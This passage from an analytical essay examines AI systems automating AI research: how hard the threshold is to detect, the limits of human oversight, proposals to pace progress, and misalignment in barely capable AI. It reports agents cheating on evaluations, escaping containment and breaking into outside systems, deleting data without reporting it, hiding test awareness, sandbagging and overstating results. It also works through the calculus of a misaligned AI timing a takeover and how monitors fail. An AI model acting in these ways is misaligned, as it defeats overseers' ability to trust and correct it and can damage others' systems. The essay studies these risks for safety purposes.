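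On November 6, Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 9, Anthropic said it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Anthropic's two statements are compatible because the first was about a single model.

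Anthropic's use of expectations makes sense because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened to it before. A six-month delay in noticing would use up a quarter of a two-year window, but half of a one-year window.

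Asking staff whether AI could do their jobs is quicker, but their answers may be weak evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, it criticised the staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence.

Outsiders are in a worse position because companies use their new models internally before they release them. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Outsiders also can't see how much computing power a company gives its own agents, and that computing power may let the agents do far more than the same model does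 for a customer.

Current reporting laws do little to fix this. Chan and colleagues say that the laws either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must report. METR got access because Anthropic offered it. The material Anthropic redacted included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence behind Anthropic's November 10 decision, so the public can't judge whether that decision was right.

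### Whether people could check the work

Even if people knew that AIs had crossed the threshold, the AIs might produce more work than people could check. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) imagines 10,000 AI agents that each produce about 1,000 tokens a second, day and night, for a total of about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would read roughly 100 million words a day, or about one ten-thousandth of the total.

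Lermen assumes that the agents have enough chips for their experiments, and that when one agent is waiting for a result, others use its computing power. The conclusion doesn't depend much on these details. Even 100 agents would produce about a hundred times more text than the thousand people could read. If the number of agents instead grew with the world's computing capacity, which had been doubling every seven months, the share people could read would fall to about one millionth by 2030.

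But overseers could check a random sample instead of reading everything. If one in 100 work sessions contained a serious fault, reading 300 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one example. If only one session in a million did, they would have to read about 3 million for the same chance. Sampling therefore finds common faults much more easily than rare ones, and it works only if the readers recognise a fault when they see it.

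An AI barely good enough to automate research, making a hundred attempts for each success, would produce far more text per improvement than a good researcher would. People could check only the changes that go into the next model, but they would then rely on the AIs' account of what changed and why, and the agents in Epoch AI's trials wrote misleading accounts.

Companies can also use AIs to check other AIs. Google DeepMind has proposed having monitors that are cheap to run pass uncertain cases to more capable ones. Such a system would have to condense the work in Lermen's example ten-thousandfold, without losing anything important, for people to follow all of it. Lermen also expects people to check less carefully after the first few summaries prove correct, as studies of other automated systems have found. Frequent false alarms would have a similar effect.

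Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Researchers are already developing models that do some of this reasoning in numbers that people can't interpret. An AI told to make its successor more efficient might adopt this method, and monitors would then have less reasoning to read.

More time would help only if people could use it to make AI safer, but Lermen argues that automation will speed up capability research much more than alignment research. Capability research has clear scores to aim at, such as the share of problems solved in SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test. The best models solved about 20% when OpenAI released the test in 2024, and over 85% by early 2026. There is no comparable score for whether an AI is honest or would accept correction. Alignment research also has to settle conceptual questions, such as what an AI should do when two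 people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

Some alignment problems can be scored, however, like the one Anthropic gave its agents in April 2026. The imbalance would probably be greatest with an AI whose judgement was only just good enough for research. It could raise a benchmark score by trial and error, but it would be bad at judging whether a safety argument was sound. While AIs were close to the threshold, people would have to do much of that work themselves or find ways to turn more of it into problems that can be scored.

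### Proposals for lengthening the window

Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, want governments to consider making companies report standard measures of automation. These could include AI's share of research contributions, how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how research spending is split between people, experiments and running AIs. Companies could also report which high-stakes decisions involve AIs, how people oversee them, and any incidents. An older talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, recommended that companies track the pace of software progress themselves. Reporting to a government or an auditor would add an outside check.

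Reports could help people notice an acceleration sooner, though they wouldn't slow anything down. Chan and colleagues also suggest that independent evaluators test new models before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at power plants.

They also suggest pacing rules. A government could let a company continue only if it had good monitoring, or limit how much AI abilities could increase in a given period. It could also prepare ways to pause particular research in a data centre. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more specific rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which would make frontier companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky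 training, but opposes a general pause.

How much the wait would slow progress depends on whether research continues during it. In the modelled case, with improvements every three months, progress became ten times as fast after seven rounds, or 21 months. If all research stopped for 90 days in each round, reaching that speed would take 42 months. If a company could keep working with its previous model during the wait, it would take about 24 months. The main benefit of the wait would then be the chance to study each new model before using it for research, rather than a large delay.

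The rule would also need a careful definition of "much stronger". A company that deployed a slightly better version every week might never trigger the wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that had gone through a wait.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped the rules to suit itself, often by making it harder for new companies to compete (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The charge is more plausible for the risk assessments and outside tests than for the wait. Assessments and tests have fixed costs, which a small company would find harder to bear. The wait would mostly affect whichever company had the strongest model, and would give its rivals time to catch up.

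Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse pacing powers, for instance by slowing every company except one it favoured. Slower progress would also delay benefits such as new medical treatments.

Competition makes it unlikely that a company would adopt such rules alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic accepts evaluators on its premises but will adopt other pacing measures only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also claims in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build their own successors. If only one country had rules, companies elsewhere could continue, so Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways of verifying international agreements.

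Anthropic has some plans that don't depend on its rivals. It intends to record critical development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people and AIs. This would help people oversee the volume of work, provided the AIs doing the searching were reliable.

### Which proposals need a small margin

Amodei's wait depends heavily on the margin being small. People might learn enough in 90 days about a model slightly better than one they already know. They would have much less chance of doing so with the kind of AI Byrnes expects, which could go from unimpressive to superhuman with little further research. A limit on how fast abilities can grow has the same weakness. It could keep a barely sufficient AI near the threshold for longer, but would come too late for one already far past it.

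Reporting can work even if the margin is large, as long as AI takes over research gradually beforehand, because the reports would show AI's share of the work rising before the final step. But reports would give little warning if a small group discovered a new kind of AI, especially if the reporting rules applied only to the largest companies.

Independent tests before internal use, isolated computers and the ability to pause work in a data centre would help even if the first AI able to automate AI research were much better than it needed to be. They would matter more in that case, because people would have less time to respond after the AI started work. Better monitoring is necessary either way, because an AI whose judgement is barely good enough can still write code that is hard to follow.

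## What misalignment would look like in a barely sufficient AI

An AI that is barely able to do AI research should make mistakes that people notice, so developers might catch its misalignment while they can still correct it. But the same AI would be helping to build a more capable successor, and it might not be good enough at safety research to keep its own misalignment out of that successor.

### Mistakes people can see

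The hopeful argument is that an AI barely able to automate AI research will misbehave clumsily enough for developers to notice. They can then study the failure, change the training and continue. A far more capable AI might hide the same fault until it was too late to correct.

Present models partly fit this description. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues say in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write out what they intend to do or take obviously deceptive actions. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a model that kept trying to cheat on a hacking test that a setup error had made impossible to solve. The model eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into the institute's own systems, which set off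 a security alert but caused no damage.

The attempt could have succeeded against weaker security, so people survived this mistake partly because they had prepared for it. However, Chan and colleagues report that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their containment environment during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Most known failures of AI agents have done little harm. *Your AIs don't do what you want* cites the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, which lists 3,607 incidents that users reported publicly. About 79% caused negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% caused severe harm, meaning critical or irreversible damage. Nobody has verified the reports, and the list leaves out any incidents that people didn't notice.

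The harm a mistake does also depends on what the AI has access to. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test run by the security startup Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up disk space. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. The same carelessness with the only copy of a frontier model could waste months of training.

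### Skills that help to hide a fault

An AI whose research judgement is barely good enough could still be far better than people at writing code or finding security holes, and those skills could help it get around monitoring. This is a problem for the hopeful argument, which assumes that an AI weak at research is also weak at hiding its faults.

Models can already recognise some tests without mentioning it. Lermen cites Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos Preview, which found signs in the model's internal activity that it recognised a test in 29% of transcripts. The model mentioned this in only about 1% of transcripts. When researchers suppressed the recognition inside the model, it misbehaved slightly more often. Even a model that is mediocre at research may therefore behave better in tests than in its actual work.

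Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't help much. In AISI's tests, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating, then did it anyway. AISI doesn't conclude that the models meant to deceive anyone, since some may have misunderstood the rules. It caught the cheating by having another AI read the full record of each model's actions, and even that may have missed some.

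A fault can also be well hidden without the AI having any skill at hiding it or intending to. Developers often train models on human approval, which removes only the errors that people notice. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in its research, and reviewers can spot 50 of them. If training removes 45 of those 50 and none of the others, 55 errors remain, and reviewers can spot only 5 of them, or 9%, compared with half before. The work has improved, but reviewers may think the model is more reliable than it is.

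### Whether stronger models cheat less

If stronger models cheated less, a barely sufficient AI would be more likely to cheat than its successors, but the problem might fade as AI improved. The broadest recent evidence comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. It tested 20 models in 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. The table combines Gray Swan's published figures with others that InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported from the same test.

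| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The strongest models are among those that cheated least, but ability explains only part of the pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated as often as the less capable Claude Opus 5.5, and almost four times as often as GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model. The developer seems to matter more, since OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least.

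In its own tests, AISI found no clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and it thinks the way a company trains a model strongly affects how much it cheats. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. The rate didn't fall steadily across these three successive models from one company. These rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks were different.

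A barely sufficient AI might cheat more than tests on ordinary tasks suggest. Bowkis and colleagues report that cheating and false claims of success seem to get worse as tasks get harder. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. An AI barely able to do research would spend much of its time on problems near the limit of its ability, where honest attempts often fail.

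Even if only 0.8% of agent sessions involved cheating, a laboratory running 100,000 sessions a day would have 800 such sessions to find every day. Models that learn to cheat during training can also go on to misbehave in more serious ways, as happened in an Anthropic study from August 2026 that InternetUA mentions.

### Why safety results are harder to check

Cheating does the most damage where people can't easily tell whether the work succeeded, and safety research has many tasks like that. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of research by how people check it. In "number-go-up" research, they look at whether a score improved. In normal science, such as biology, they check whether an experiment was sound and whether the explanation predicts new results. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can only think about an argument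 and debate it, and experts often still disagree.

AI capabilities research is mostly normal science and work to raise scores. Much alignment research is normal science too, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. But alignment also has a large conceptual part, such as working out how an AI might go wrong and whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. Lermen likewise argues that automation will favour capabilities research.

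Alignment researchers most want to know whether an AI would do serious harm if it had the chance, but they can't safely give it that chance. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can learn from these. Physicists in the nineteenth century mistakenly believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and later experiments corrected them. But a company that wrongly decides its AI is safe might release it before anyone finds the error.

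The consequences of being wrong also differ. If a flawed idea about capabilities ruins a training run, the company loses time and money and tries again. Carlsmith points out that there may be no second try if the flaw is in the argument that an AI won't cause a catastrophe.

Good individual studies can still add up to a bad conclusion. Suppose people think a new AI has a 50% chance of scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own aims. They run ten tests, each of which an honest AI always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a schemer has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so a perfect record reduces the probability of scheming to about 0.1%.

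Now suppose all ten tests depend on the same assumption about how AIs behave, and this assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a schemer would pass every test. A schemer's chance of passing all ten then rises to about 10%, and an AI that passes all ten still has a 9% probability of being a schemer, more than 90 times the first answer. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of error is more likely when AIs do the research, because copies of one model share the same training and blind spots.

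### Building a successor safely

Carlsmith's goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do every mental task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. An AI barely able to automate AI research could be far below that level, so for a time AIs might be able to build more capable AIs but not make them safe.

*Anti-Slop Interventions?* (Demski, 2025) describes how this could go wrong without any scheming. "Slop" is AI output that looks good but is worthless. In a scenario Demski takes from John Wentworth, a company asks an early AI how to align superintelligence. The AI gives a plausible but wrong answer, the company's safety team can't tell that it's wrong, and the company uses it to build something much more powerful.

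Demski's evidence came from using AI for mathematics. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose false proofs fooled him for a while, and he took longer to find the holes in proofs by o1, a later OpenAI model. A computer can now check many mathematical proofs, but it can't check in the same way whether an AI is safe. This difference between the models also gives some support to the hopeful reading, because the weaker model's errors were easier to find.

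One reader objected that an AI whose safety ideas were slop would also have worthless ideas for improving itself, so it couldn't build anything dangerous. Demski replied that a company can quickly test whether proposed improvements work in the short term and discard those that don't. Long-term effects are harder to test. An AI might therefore produce hundreds of useless ideas, a few that make its successor more capable, and some with harmful effects that appear only later.

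This answer seems right for an AI near the minimal threshold, which could advance capabilities by trial and error. The same reader also argued that slop isn't the main problem, because building a superintelligence is easier than making it safe. Companies may therefore build an unsafe one first, even if their AIs admit that they don't know how to make it safe. Demski thinks an honest "I don't know" would still be much better than a convincing wrong answer, if the company takes it seriously.

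A small step from one AI to the next could make the successor easier to align. Bowkis and colleagues describe the hope that each generation of AIs, working with people, will be good enough to check a successor that is only slightly more capable. But smaller steps also mean more steps at which alignment could fail. If each generation has a 95% chance of producing a safe successor, and nobody can repair a failure later, the chance that all seven generations succeed is about 70%. With fourteen smaller steps, the risk at each step would have to fall from 5% to about 2.5% to keep the same overall chance.

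Faults can pass from one generation of AI to the next by accident. Suppose an AI designs a test of honesty that rewards confident answers. Every later AI trained to do well on the test will learn to sound confident, and this will look like progress. Bowkis and colleagues warn that flaws in AI-designed measures could spread this way to all the research that uses them. An AI that misunderstands honesty will also tend to misjudge its successor's honesty, so it may approve a fault they share.

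People don't have to leave all this to a barely sufficient AI. Carlsmith stresses that even an alignment MVP could work under human supervision. Before one exists, AIs could run many alignment experiments that people know how to check, including experiments on how to check the harder work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in a specialised field out of an AI's training data, then see whether non-experts can use the AI to reach the same results. But this takes time and chips, and a company racing to improve capabilities may not provide enough of either.

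### What the automated alignment experiment found

The best available test of these ideas is Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, in which Claude agents did much better than two human researchers on an alignment problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the agents the problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. A barely sufficient AI would face a similar problem with its successor.

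The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The strong model had eight times as many parameters as the weak one, and the weak model's unreliable judgements were the only labels that the agents had for training it. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

(strong model's result − weak model's result) / (strong model's result with correct labels − weak model's result).

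For instance, if the weak model were right 60% of the time and the strong model 80% of the time after training on correct labels, the human researchers' score of 0.23 would mean 64.6% accuracy, and the agents' score of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel and shared their findings. People gave each agent a different broad direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents quickly converged on a few ideas and made slower progress, so the result still depended partly on human judgement about what to study.

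The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system, and it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they implemented it badly, but also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they were developed on.

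The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some changed a single answer and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to evaluate, so they didn't need either model's judgment. When the researchers blocked one trick, the agents found others.

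This is partly encouraging because people caught the cheating and could understand the agents' methods. Checking a method took far less time than inventing it would have. But the researchers knew the right answers, and the strong model wasn't trying to mislead anyone. A company aligning a new frontier model couldn't count on either. Wen and colleagues also expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce methods that people can't easily verify.

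### Whether a harmful AI would wait

Some people extend the threshold argument to catastrophe. They expect that AIs barely able to cause a catastrophe will do so before much smarter AIs exist. Even simple programs can do serious damage when people put them in charge of something important. For example, trading programs contributed to a brief stock-market crash in 2010 that wiped out about a trillion dollars in market value.

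The main reply is that a misaligned AI might wait until it is stronger. Suppose it has a 99% chance of taking over today and a 1% chance that people catch it and shut it down. If another week of self-improvement would reduce that 1% risk to 0.0001%, waiting could be worthwhile. An AI with only a 5% chance of taking over today would have even more to gain by waiting.

Waiting is risky for the AI too. Let *p* be its chance of success if it acts now, *q* its chance if it acts later, and *s* the chance that it will still be running with the same aims then. Waiting is better if *s* × *q* is greater than *p*. If *p* is 99%, waiting is better only if *s* is above 99%. If *p* is 5% and *q* is 99%, waiting is better even if *s* is only 6%.

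A barely sufficient AI might not be in use for long, since companies replace their models every few months. For its aims to outlast it, it would have to make sure that its successor shared them. Carlsmith notes that AIs that escaped human control would probably have to solve the alignment problem for themselves. An AI barely able to do research might be no better at this than its developers.

I think the claim that barely capable AIs will do harm first is convincing for accidents, because a careless AI doesn't choose when it causes harm. An AI with poor judgement may also overestimate its chances of success and act too soon. The claim is much weaker for an AI that plans well. A year without trouble from such an AI would be only weak evidence that it was safe.

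### Which faults a small margin exposes

Misalignment in a barely sufficient AI is easiest to catch when it leaves evidence that people can interpret, such as a deleted file, a false score or a clumsy attempt to get into another system. An AI that plans badly will leave more of this evidence. Its limitations make detection less easy when the misbehaviour uses one of its strongest skills, for example if it hides a security flaw in code that no reviewer fully understands.

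Deliberately poor work, which researchers call sandbagging, could be harder to detect in a barely sufficient AI than in a stronger one. People would ask why if a brilliant researcher started producing mediocre safety research, but they would expect it from an AI that could only just do the job. Such an AI could therefore hold back its best ideas without attracting attention.

Honest mistakes in safety research are more dangerous when the AI is barely capable enough to automate research, especially if it writes much better than it reasons. Its poor judgement would produce more wrong conclusions, and its fluent writing would make them persuasive. Agents in Epoch AI's study have already overstated their results. A more capable AI that was trying to be honest would make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones would be harder to spot.

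Companies can measure how well their checks work by planting errors. If reviewers find 80 of 100 planted errors, they probably miss about a fifth of similar ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI to hide errors in a body of research while another team uses an AI to search for them. Planting errors works less well for the kinds that nobody would think to plant. For example, an AI might reveal a test's purpose to the model being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py", something a human researcher would be unlikely to do.
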